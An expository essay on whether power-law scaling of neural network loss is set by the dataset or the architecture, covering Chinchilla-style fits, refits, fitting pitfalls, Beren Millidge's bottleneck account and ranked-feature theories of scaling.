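# Whether power-law scaling of neural networks reflects the dataset or the architecture

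## What a scaling law measures and how its exponent is estimated

A neural scaling law is a fitted relation between a neural network's loss (its average error) and its number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. Over wide ranges, the relation is usually close to a power law plus a constant, so each tenfold increase in one of these quantities removes the same fraction of the loss above that constant. Researchers have found such laws in language modelling, image classification, machine translation and speech recognition, and AI developers use them to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

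Researchers disagree about where the power law comes from. One explanation is that it comes from the data, because text and images contain regularities of every size and any competent learner picks them up in roughly the same order. A second is that the steepness of the law depends on how well the learner suits the task. A third is that generic mechanisms inside the network produce the law whatever the details of the data. Much of the dispute concerns the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls with scale. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to a few dozen or a few hundred training runs, and the published estimates have changed substantially for reasons unrelated to data or architecture.

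### The formula and its parts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. Training minimises a quantity called the objective, which for most language models is this same loss. The optimiser, such as SGD, AdamW or Muon, is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) in small steps based on the slope of the objective. The architecture is how the computations that use those parameters are arranged, for example as a transformer, a recurrent network or a convolutional network.

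N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) relates the three as C ≈ 6ND. Running a transformer forward takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the updates takes about four more.

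The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and summarised the final losses as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the group built with its help. E is the irreducible loss, which remains even as N and D grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, since even a perfect predictor can't know the next word for certain. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens and for taking only finitely many optimisation steps. Because each step in these runs used fresh tokens, a fit of this kind can't separate the effect of limited data from the effect of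 limited steps. The two penalties make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how fast it falls, and the coefficients A and B set its initial size.

The constant E can depend on the architecture as well as on the entropy of the data. A model given only the previous token will level off at a higher loss than one given a whole page, however many parameters it has.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the five constants from the same experiments. With its values, the Chinchilla model (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) has penalties of about 0.08 for size and 0.08 for data, on top of an E of 1.82. Gopher, an older model that used about as much compute (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), has penalties of about 0.05 and 0.13. Its total predicted loss is higher than Chinchilla's, and extra text could reduce that loss much more than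 extra parameters could.

Compute-optimal training applies that comparison by choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed C. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)), so the ratio of tokens to parameters changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that this ratio stays nearly constant because the estimates of α and β are nearly equal. At the optimal N and D, both penalties fall as C^(−γ), where the compute exponent γ is αβ/(α+β). Since γ is roughly half of α or β when those two are similar, an exponent is hard to interpret without knowing which resource it refers to.

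### Exponents, coefficients and the compute multiplier

Taking logarithms of a single power law gives log(L − E) = log A − α log N, so plotting L − E against N on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The exponent α is the steepness of the line, and the coefficient A sets its height.

Researchers often compare two methods by how many times more compute one needs to reach the same loss as the other. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) use this compute multiplier throughout *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* because it makes a change of exponent easy to see. Suppose two methods have the same irreducible loss E and the same loss at some starting budget, but their reducible losses fall with compute exponents of 0.05 and 0.06. A 100,000-fold increase in compute halves the second method's reducible loss, since 100,000^(−0.06) = 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5. The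 first method needs a 1,000,000-fold increase to do the same, since 1,000,000^(−0.05) is also 10^(−0.3), so it needs 10 times as much compute as the second. If the second method's compute rises another 100,000-fold, the first needs 100 times as much to match it.

A better coefficient, by contrast, gives the same multiplier at every budget. If both methods have exponent 0.05 and the second has a coefficient 11% lower, the multiplier is (1/0.89)^(1/0.05), which is again about 10. A comparison at a single size can't distinguish a better coefficient from a better exponent. The multiplier also changes with scale if the two methods have different values of E, even if their exponents are equal.

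### What happens when the constant is left out

The straight line appears only after subtracting E, and E is unknown. For example, if L = 1.7 + x^(−0.3), the loss falls from 2.70 to 1.83 as x rises from 1 to 1,000. Fitting a straight line to L itself on logarithmic axes, without subtracting the 1.7, gives an exponent of about 0.06 instead of the true 0.3.

At any point, the slope of the raw loss equals the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. At x = 1 that share is 37% and the slope is 0.11, while at x = 1,000 the share is 7% and the slope is 0.02. The fitted slope therefore depends on the range as well as on the law, so two people with the same learner and the same data will report different exponents if one of them trained larger models. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, find that leaving out the constant can easily shrink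 an exponent by more than a factor of two.

The two best-known sets of exponents appear to differ because only one of the fits included a constant. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws without one and found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. They expected the loss to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their range. Hoffmann and colleagues included a constant of 1.69 and found exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which imply a compute exponent of about 0.15, three times the older figure. The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rescales the two laws so that they can share one graph. By its formulas, the older law gives a loss of 2.64 at 10^20 FLOPs and 2.10 at 10^22, while the newer one gives 2.61 and 2.14. At 10^30, far beyond any run, they give 0.83 and 1.72. Between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, a straight line through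 the newer curve has a slope of about 0.055, close to the older exponent of 0.050, so the two laws can describe nearly the same losses even though their exponents differ by a factor of three.

The missing constant probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a curve with that constant should bend visibly over the range that Kaplan's group covered. Hoffmann and colleagues point to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the optimiser's steps towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group used one schedule for all its models. The loss in the middle of such a run is worse than the loss of a run planned to stop there, so the results make training on less data look worse than it is. The earlier models were also smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters. The two groups also counted parameters differently. Kaplan's law leaves out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens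 into vectors, which is a large part of a small model. Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce the disagreement about how to split compute between N and D from this difference in counting.

### The refit

The Chinchilla estimates also changed when Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted the formula. They did not have the original losses, so they read each point's position from the image file of the published scatter plot and its loss from the point's colour. This recovered 245 runs. They left out five with extremely little data for their model size and fitted the formula to the other 240. The parameter exponent hardly changed, but the data exponent rose from 0.285 to 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, and E rose from 1.69 to 1.82.

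Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes, neither related to language. The original fit averaged its error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before the constants reached their best values. The printed version then rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Early stopping also explains the original paper's strangely narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates compute to the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

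Their own estimate also depends on which runs are included. When they put the five excluded runs back, the data exponent rose to 0.452, with a standard error of 0.054. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of web text, forced the two exponents to be equal, and got 0.353 for both. In the table, the compute exponents below the first row follow from γ = αβ/(α+β).

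| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Constant E | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | none | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 0.178 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs | 0.345 | 0.452 | 1.89 | 0.196 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 1.87 | 0.176 |

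The second, third and fourth rows come from the same experiments. Anyone testing a theory that predicts a data exponent has to choose among the three.

### Good fits that disagree

Even a careful fit does not settle the exponents, because they can trade off against E. A slightly larger E with a steeper power law gives nearly the same curve through the observed points. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) show this in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* with a transformer trained on images. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 were almost identical over the runs used for fitting. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but 0.40 best predicted the error at larger amounts of data. They conclude that an exponent should be judged by how well it extrapolates to runs not used in the fit.

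Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how serious this problem is for the five-constant formula. They fitted each of four published sets of runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set of runs, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread comes from fitting programs that stop before reaching the optimum, as Chinchilla's did. But in a synthetic example where both fits were provably within 1% of the best possible, the predictions differed 75-fold.

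The formula may also be slightly wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla law describes Hoffmann's runs well when it is fitted to all of them. When it is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) replaces the sum of two penalties with a form in which size and data interact. On one full grid of runs, both formulas explain over 99% of the variation. When they were fitted to a sparser selection from the same grid, the new formula had about a sixth of the old one's error on the most distant held-out runs, though the old one still did better in some settings. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate exponents without the two-variable formula by fitting a separate curve in N, with its own constant, for each fixed value of D. They also check that a power law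 fits better than an exponential decay, which is a minimum test before discussing where a power law comes from.

### Comparing two learners fairly

In most experiments on the origin of the law, researchers train two learners on the same data, fit a law to each, and compare exponents. Most of the errors above can create a false difference between the exponents or hide a real one.

Tuning matters most, I would guess, in any honest ranking of these errors.

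A scaling law is supposed to describe the best loss a learner can reach at each size, which Barkeshli and colleagues define as the minimum over learning rate, batch size and other optimiser settings. If a researcher tunes a learner at a small size and reuses those settings at every size, its losses drift away from that minimum as the models grow, making the exponent look shallower. Chen and colleagues therefore fit a separate recipe, with its own scaling of the settings, for each architecture they compare.

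The way compute is split between parameters and data can also change the measured exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assumes the Chinchilla formula is correct and compares the split that Kaplan's group recommended with the optimal one. At large budgets, the factor by which Kaplan's split needs more compute to reach the same loss grows as something close to a power law in compute. Under that split, the amount of data grows only as about C^0.27, where C is compute. With the refitted data exponent, the reducible loss eventually falls with an exponent near 0.10, compared with 0.18 under optimal training, even though the architecture, data and objective are the same.

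Both learners also need the same text and the same tokens, since changing the vocabulary changes what loss per token measures. Their parameters should be counted the same way, and their sizes should cover the same range, because a slope fitted without the right constant depends on that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends checking the residuals, the gaps between the fitted curve and the runs. If the residuals follow a pattern, the formula is missing something, and its exponent is suspect.

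If two learners' estimated data exponents each have a standard error of 0.02, and the errors are independent, the estimates must differ by nearly 0.06 before the gap exceeds twice its standard error. A gap that size is large in practice. Suppose two learners with exponents of 0.41 and 0.35 start level. After the first learner's data increases 100,000-fold, the second needs about seven times as much data as the first to match its performance. So "no significant difference in exponent" is weak evidence of equality unless the study reports how small a difference it could have detected.

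### The form claim and the exponent claim

The view that the data determines the scaling law has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version, the form claim, is that structure in the data explains why the loss follows a power law, though the learner may still influence the exponent. The exponent claim adds that the data determines the exponent too, so changing the learner changes only the coefficient when nothing else limits learning. Practitioners also usually hold that architecture mostly changes the coefficient, a view that Chen and colleagues trace to Hestness et al. (2017), among others.

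Two well-tuned learners with clearly different exponents on the same data would refute the exponent claim but not the form claim. A power law in the loss on data that contain no power law would count against the form claim, at least in its simplest version. Equal exponents on the same data would not establish the exponent claim, because a rival view also predicts them. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that generic mechanisms in the network fix the exponents, while data and architectural details mainly change the coefficients. They therefore also expect two transformers trained on the same text to share an exponent. Distinguishing their view from the exponent claim requires changing the data and checking whether the exponent changes too.

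Existing fits offer limited help with that. Liu and Gore predict a data exponent of one third and cite both the original Chinchilla value of 0.28 and the refitted value of 0.37 as close to it.

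## The bottleneck account and its premises

Beren Millidge, a cofounder of the AI company Zyphra who blogs under his first name, has argued in three posts that scaling laws come mainly from the data. In *The Scaling Laws are in Our Stars* (March 2025), he objects to treating a scaling law as a property of a particular model. On 15 August 2026 he added a long list of things that have to go right before a network improves smoothly with size. On 30 August 2026 he combined the two ideas, writing that once nothing else limits learning, the model becomes "a compressed mirror of the dataset" and its loss curve shows the structure of the data.

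A bottleneck is whatever currently keeps a model from learning more of the data's structure, such as gradients that fade before they reach the early layers. On the bottleneck account, a poor architecture, optimiser or objective can hide the scaling law, but none of the three creates it.

jbetker (2023) gave an earlier and blunter version of the idea in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he wrote that networks of quite different design, trained long enough on the same images, end up producing the same images. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. His claim is about where training ends, while Beren's is about how the loss approaches its final value. Two learners can approach the same final loss at different rates, so jbetker could be right even if the exponents depend on the architecture.

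### The argument in steps

Beren doesn't lay his argument out formally. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The data hold learnable structure at every scale.
2. The objective rewards learning all of it.
3. The architecture can express that structure and can pass useful gradients to most of its parameters.
4. The optimiser can keep reducing the loss until the data or the architecture sets a limit.
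5. Hence the loss curve takes the shape of the data.

Beren also requires good infrastructure, meaning enough hardware and the software to train on it. This matters less to the logic because it determines whether anyone can run the experiment. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar list on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that included a broad distribution of data, long training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. So the premises are not unique to Beren. Most of the argument lies in the step from them to the fifth line.

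Premise 1 concerns features, which are regularities in the data that lower the loss once a model has learned them. A model learns common features first, such as which words often follow "of", and rarer or more intricate ones later. Beren thinks natural text contains an almost endless supply of features. He supported this in 2025 with the covariance of natural datasets, and in 2026 he added an explanation based on the hierarchical structure of the world. The premise can fail if the data are so simple that a model learns everything and a larger one gains nothing, or if they are mostly noise, which leaves nothing further to learn at any size.

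For premise 2, Beren contrasts next-token prediction with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A tagger trained on a huge collection of text needs a vocabulary, some grammar and a few neighbouring words. Other structure in the text, such as how an argument develops over ten pages, barely lowers its loss. A next-token predictor trained on the same text can use all of that structure. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a model can minimise its average loss only by matching the distribution of the text. Each next-token target also carries more information, up to 16 bits for a token from a vocabulary of 65,536, compared with at most 4 bits for a label from a set of 16 tags.

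Beren describes the objective as projecting the data onto whatever part of them the task needs. His conclusion that the scaling curve's shape reflects the data therefore applies only to that part, so two objectives could give different exponents on the same text without contradicting him.

Premise 3 requires more than the ability to represent the right function. A two-layer network can represent any function if it is wide enough, but Beren points out that it does so very inefficiently when features build on one another. He also wants few built-in assumptions. He argues that a strong inductive bias (a preference for some solutions over others before seeing data) helps a small model, but that no hand-made assumption fits real data perfectly, so a more general learner does better with enough compute. He makes an exception for convolutions, which suit images and sound. If he is right, the two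 learners' curves cross, so they can't differ only in their coefficients. The biased learner must have a shallower exponent or a higher constant, and Beren would presumably count its bias as a bottleneck.

### The telescope

Beren explains the account by comparing a larger model to a larger telescope, which resolves finer detail, and longer training to a longer exposure. In the August version, a wide aperture gathers more light and a long exposure averages out the noise, so an astronomer can get a sharp picture with either and a better one with both. Larger models and longer training both use compute, and the Chinchilla law describes the trade-off between them.

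The other premises also have counterparts in the telescope analogy. There must be something in the sky to photograph, the instrument's internal noise must be low, and the light must leave a mark on the plate. If the mirror is flawed, a larger telescope of the same design produces a larger blurred picture, and the blur comes from the mirror rather than the stars. Similarly, when a badly conditioned network stops improving, Beren would not attribute this to the data.

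But the number of stars in the picture depends on the telescope as well as the sky. If an astronomer doubles the aperture, the number of additional stars that appear depends on how many faint stars there are for each bright one, and on how much fainter a star the wider aperture can reveal. The second factor is a matter of optics. As well-made telescopes get larger, their sensitivity improves at much the same rate, because they all collect light in the same way. The exponent claim needs something similar to hold for neural networks.

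### From parameters to features

Suppose that after a model has learned the k most important features, its reducible loss is proportional to k^(−a), where a depends only on the data and the objective. Suppose also that a model with N parameters learns a number of features proportional to N^s. Its reducible loss is then proportional to N^(−as). For data with a = 0.35, the parameter exponent is 0.35 when s = 1 and 0.28 when s = 0.8. In both cases the loss follows a power law, and the models learn the same features in the same order.

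The data determine one factor of the exponent, and the learner could determine the other. Beren takes s to be 1, so a model ten times larger learns ten times as many features. He infers this from scaling laws being power laws, but the inference fails because any positive s gives a power law. In the 30 August post, he simply assumes the linear relation.

A better argument supports it, at least as an upper limit, because a parameter can store only so many bits. If the features are independent facts, so that a model can't work out one from the others, then ten times as many parameters can hold only about ten times as many facts, and in the long run s can't exceed 1. The data do limit the exponent for features of this kind, whatever the architecture. But the argument doesn't show that good learners reach the limit, and many regularities are not independent facts. A model that learns the procedure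 for multiplication gains millions of correct products at once, while a model that memorises must store each one separately. The two models would divide the same text into different lists of features, with different values of a.

Beren also changes his assumption about training time between the posts. In March 2025 he assumes that the network learns each feature at a speed proportional to the feature's size, so small features take longer. On 30 August 2026 he assumes that each feature needs roughly the same number of samples. These assumptions give different data exponents for the same data, so the claim about the exponent also requires choosing between them.

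### How engineers removed the bottlenecks

Beren argues that researchers were slow to notice the benefits of bigger models because making a network bigger usually failed until they had dealt with each premise well enough.

Much of Beren's history concerns signals fading or exploding inside the network. Training sends a gradient backwards through the layers, and each layer rescales it. If each of 100 layers shrinks the gradient by a tenth, only about 0.003% of it reaches the first layer. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct path back. Normalisation rescales the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, to a standard size. Beren notes that the size of the activations in a random network grows as the square root of the width, so a network 100 times wider has activations 10 times larger. Problems like this can therefore be ruinous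 in a large model even if they were harmless in a small one.

Beren thinks large-scale training became possible only with the Adam optimiser, and that SGD would usually fail today even with momentum, which averages recent gradients. SGD applies one step size to every parameter, while Adam adjusts the step for each parameter using a record of its recent gradients. He regards the Muon optimiser as a further improvement. Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, were another obstacle, because trying many settings on a full-sized model is too expensive. He credits muP and unit scaling, which adjust the initial weights and step sizes as a network grows so that settings found on a small model still work on a large one.

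The data changed too. Researchers typically trained networks on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, for about 100 passes. By Beren's account, language models are almost always trained for fewer than four passes over their text, and even then only over selected parts. Memorising individual examples therefore helps less, and the same idea appears in many different wordings.

Beren describes this as a practitioner's recollection, and he gives no loss curves from before and after any of these changes. His account makes it plausible that large networks trained badly without them, but it doesn't show whether each change made the exponent steeper, lowered the coefficient, or only stopped training from crashing.

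One older result fits the bottleneck account awkwardly. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that Adam and SGD had the same data exponent, as did two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network. If SGD had been a bottleneck on the exponent in those experiments, Adam should have had a steeper curve. Perhaps SGD falls behind only in larger models, or perhaps it is worse only by a constant factor. Either way, the result is consistent with the exponent claim but weakens part of Beren's account of the field's history.

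### Which claim is Beren making?

Beren labels the 2025 post "pretty uncertain" and admits that its model is not completely rigorous. He describes much of the 15 August post as vibes and tacit knowledge from training models.

Beren believes that the dataset mainly sets the general shape of a scaling law, but he grants that "the specific scaling coefficients" depend on both the dataset and the type of model. This is his most important concession, but he never says which coefficients he means. If he means only the multiplier in front of the power law, his claim about the exponent stands. If he means all the fitted numbers, including the exponent, he has given up that claim and kept only the one about the law's form. His examples don't settle the question. He mentions that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, have "superior" scaling laws to ordinary transformers,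 but a superior curve could be lower, steeper or both.

| Post | What Beren writes | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Beren, March 2025 | Expressive enough architectures "will all show a power-law like scaling" on large natural datasets | The form claim |
| Beren, March 2025 | A bigger model moves further down the slope of the data's own spectrum | The exponent claim, if s = 1 |
| Beren, 15 August 2026 | The transformer is perhaps the first member of a "general universality class" | The exponent claim, if he uses the term as physicists do |
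| Beren, 30 August 2026 | The shape of the laws reflects the "intrinsic 'shape' of the data" | The exponent claim, if shape includes steepness |
| Beren, 30 August 2026 | The data's power-law structure is "the upper bound on the learner" | The exponent claim, as a ceiling |
| Beren, 30 August 2026 | Very simple or noisy data can "affect the exponents" but preserve the power law | The form claim, and data as one influence on the exponent |

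In physics, a universality class is a set of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. Beren may use the term only to mean a family of architectures that are all general enough to scale.

Noisy data does not change the scaling exponent unless the noise disrupts training in some other way. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in a dataset are random characters. The average loss is then nine tenths of the loss on real text plus a fixed amount for the noise. This changes the irreducible loss and shrinks the reducible loss by a tenth at every size. The model also sees a tenth less real text, which changes only a coefficient. The exponent will therefore appear to change only if someone fits the curve without its constant.

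Beren's favourite practical example has a similar form. In it, features for advanced mathematics begin at about rank 1,000,000 in ordinary web text, and better data selection moves them up to rank 100,000 or 10,000. He estimates that a model then needs 10 to 100 times fewer resources to reach the same mathematical ability. If every such feature moves up by the same factor, the saving is the same at every scale, as with a better coefficient, so better data can make a large difference without changing the exponent.

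### The risk that the account cannot fail

The exponent claim can be defended in a way that no result could refute. Suppose two well-tuned transformers have data exponents of 0.30 and 0.35 on the same text. A defender can say that the one with the smaller exponent has a bottleneck. If a new design then reaches 0.40, the defender can say that both earlier models had one. If some learner shows no power law at all, the defender can say that it has a worse bottleneck or that the data is too simple.

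Philosophers know this problem from laws that hold "other things being equal", such as the law that higher demand raises prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma for laws that assume nothing interferes. The law about prices is false without that qualification, because something sometimes interferes, but adding it may reduce the law to the claim that higher demand raises prices except when it doesn't. This danger is smaller if the law includes a complete list of the things that could interfere.

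Beren seems to supply such a list by naming ten ways to fail at scaling, but one of them is a subtle bug in the code, which he says can take almost innumerable forms. Other entries name a failure by its result. For example, it may be impossible to tell that an architecture is "insufficiently expressive" for the data until its loss curve turns out worse than hoped. Premise 4 has the same weakness if the only evidence that an optimiser has reached the limit set by the data is that its loss curve looks right.

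Beren suggests that LSTMs and plain multilayer networks may do "worse than power-law" if they can't capture core properties of the data. For example, an architecture might have a loss of 2.0 + x^(−0.3) on text whose true irreducible loss is 1.7. Subtracting 1.7 gives a curve that flattens, with a slope of 0.23 at x = 1 and 0.09 at x = 1,000. Subtracting 2.0 gives a perfect power law with an exponent of 0.3. One researcher would report that the power law had broken down, and another that it held with a higher constant. Defenders of the account have to decide in advance which constant to subtract, or the suggestion gives them another way to avoid refutation.

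None of this makes the bottleneck account empty. Scientists often protect a central idea by blaming something else for an awkward result, and sometimes they are right. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian looks for another body pulling on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the philosopher thought this reasonable as long as the research programme keeps making new predictions and some of them come true. He objected to explanations made up afterwards to save a theory. The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey similarly proposed that anyone who asserts a law with exceptions must explain each exception by a factor that has independent evidence. For a scaling law, that means finding the bottleneck without using the exponent it is supposed to explain.

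### Repairing a bottleneck found in advance

Suppose a transformer has a data exponent of 0.35 on some text, and a researcher plans to repeat the same training runs with a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Before fitting the network's scaling curve, she measures how far back through the text its gradients reach and finds that they vanish after 200 tokens. She predicts that the network will have a smaller exponent than the transformer, and that extending the reach to 2,000 tokens will raise the exponent to 0.35.

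If the repair raises the exponent from 0.25 to 0.35, the bottleneck account has passed a test it could have failed. If the repair cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction at every size, the fault was real but affected only the coefficient. If the gradients now reach back properly and the exponent is still 0.25, a defender of the account must find another fault and measure that one too. Several failed repairs would make it more likely that 0.25 is the exponent of this learner on this text.

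An exponent of 0.45 after the repair would be just as awkward, because the transformer would then be below the ceiling even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. The researcher should also extend the transformer in a similar way. If its reach was already sufficient, its exponent should not change.

Other quantities on Beren's list could also be measured beforehand, including the size of activations and gradients in each layer, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, and the share of units stuck where changes in their input have no effect. The gap of 0.10 in this example is large enough to detect, but many real gaps may be smaller.

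### A ceiling that good learners share

The upper bound gives the account more content than the mirror metaphor does. If the dataset limits how steep the exponent can be, then the exponents of good learners trained on it should cluster just below a maximum, with those of faulty learners scattered lower. Further improvements should lower the coefficient without raising the maximum. If the exponent instead depends on how well a learner suits the task, there is less reason to expect clustering, and the highest observed exponent should keep rising as people find better designs.

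The fact that no learner has beaten a given exponent doesn't show that none can, so a defender of the bottleneck account should commit to the limiting exponent beforehand, ideally by calculating it from the data. The learners in the survey also need to differ substantially. Ten transformer variants share much more than their training text, so an exponent common to all of them would fit Liu and Gore's view just as well.

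In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) suggests training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on both 2022 data and 2025 data, all with the same compute, to find out how much recent progress came from architecture and how much from data. He would bet heavily on the data. The experiment could also help here. Repeated over a wide range of compute budgets, with each model tested on fresh text from the same source as its training data, it would give four curves, one for each pairing of architecture and data.

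If the exponent claim is right, the two curves for each dataset should share an exponent, which may differ between datasets. If the architecture sets the exponent, the two curves for each architecture should share one instead. If generic mechanisms set it, all four exponents should agree, and if the match between learner and data matters, all four could differ. The architectures would have to differ more than the ones Beren had in mind, since he remarks in the same post that Qwen3, a 2025 model, has practically the same architecture as the older Llama 2. Replacing one of the architectures with a well-tuned recurrent network would make the test stronger.

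## How ranked structure in data can produce a power law in loss

The bottleneck account requires that structure in the data can produce a power law in the loss, and theorists have derived this in several ways. One derivation starts from a list of features that differ in frequency, another from the spectrum of the data, and a third from a smooth function on a low-dimensional surface. Each also assumes something about the learner, and changing that assumption often changes the exponent even though the data stay the same.

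### Features ranked by frequency

Suppose a program classifies words purely from memory, so it labels every word in its training data correctly and every new word incorrectly. Hutter (2021) chose this learner in *Learning Curve Theory* as the simplest one he could think of that might produce a power law. If feature k (here, a word) appears with probability p_k, the chance that it is missing from D training examples is (1 − p_k)^D. The expected error on the next example is therefore the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^D over all features.

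With 1,000 equally common words, that sum shrinks roughly as e^(−D/1000), so the error is about 0.005% after 10,000 examples. This exponential decay is much faster than any power law.

Real word frequencies are closer to Zipf's law, in which p_k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)) for some positive a. After D examples, the learner has almost certainly seen the words with p_k well above 1/D and has probably missed those well below it. The boundary falls at a rank n proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). The total probability of the words beyond rank n is proportional to the sum of k^(−(1+a)) over k > n, which is about n^(−a)/a. Substituting for n gives an error proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)).

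The learner is the same in both cases, so here the data alone determine whether the error follows a power law, which supports the form claim. But Hutter also considered frequencies that fall exponentially with rank, and then the error falls as 1/D. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't require one in the data, although an exponent of 1 is much larger than in most experiments.

A memoriser can't learn a general procedure such as addition. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ranked list but fills it with skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. The model assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, that every quantum lowers the loss on its own predictions by the same amount, and that a well-trained network learns the most frequently used quanta first. The reducible loss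 of a network with the first n quanta is then proportional to the total frequency of the remaining quanta, which again scales as n^(−a).

They need two more assumptions to relate n to the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is a. If the network needs the same number of examples, τ, to learn each quantum, the last quantum it learns satisfies D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), as for the memoriser, and the data exponent is a/(1+a). Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for training steps by assuming that a quantum half as frequent takes twice as many steps to learn.

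With a = 0.5, learning 100 times as many features cuts the reducible loss tenfold, since 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. The model needs 100 times as many parameters to hold them. It also needs 1,000 times as much data, because a feature at 100 times the rank is 100^1.5 = 1,000 times rarer. A tenfold fall in loss for a thousandfold rise in data means a data exponent of 1/3, the same value Liu and Gore obtain without any power law in the data.

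Michaud and colleagues checked the mechanism on artificial data. Each input has 100 ordinary bits and 500 control bits, and exactly one control bit is on. That bit selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether a particular three of the ordinary bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The frequency of the subtasks follows a power law with a = 0.4, which predicts a parameter exponent of 0.4 and a data exponent of about 0.29. Small networks with one hidden layer learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but the average loss over all the subtasks fell smoothly, as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work in a real network. However, the dataset builds in one of the model's main assumptions, because every subtask has the same difficulty.

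### How the learner enters the ranked-feature model

Some differences between learners change only the coefficient. If one network needs 10 examples of each feature and another needs 100, the second always needs ten times as much data. The exponent changes if the amount of data or number of parameters a feature needs depends on its rank. Suppose rarer features are more intricate, and the feature at rank k needs parameters in proportion to k^0.5. The first n features then need a total proportional to n^1.5, so n grows only as N^(2/3). With a = 0.5, the parameter exponent falls from 0.5 to 1/3. An architecture that could store the rarer features in as few parameters as the common ones would recover the 0.5 on the same data.

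The model also predicts that if the parameter exponent is a, the data exponent is a/(1+a), which is always smaller. Published fits for language don't obey this consistently. For the parameter exponent of 0.339 from Hoffmann's group, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.253, not far from the 0.285 that they found. In the later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, however, the parameter exponent is 0.348, so the predicted data exponent is 0.258, while the fitted one is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training steps, for which the quanta model usually predicts too small an exponent. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which parameters and steps have the same exponent. This requires the number of skills learned to grow in proportion to the number of steps, which is a different assumption about how networks learn from that of Michaud's group.

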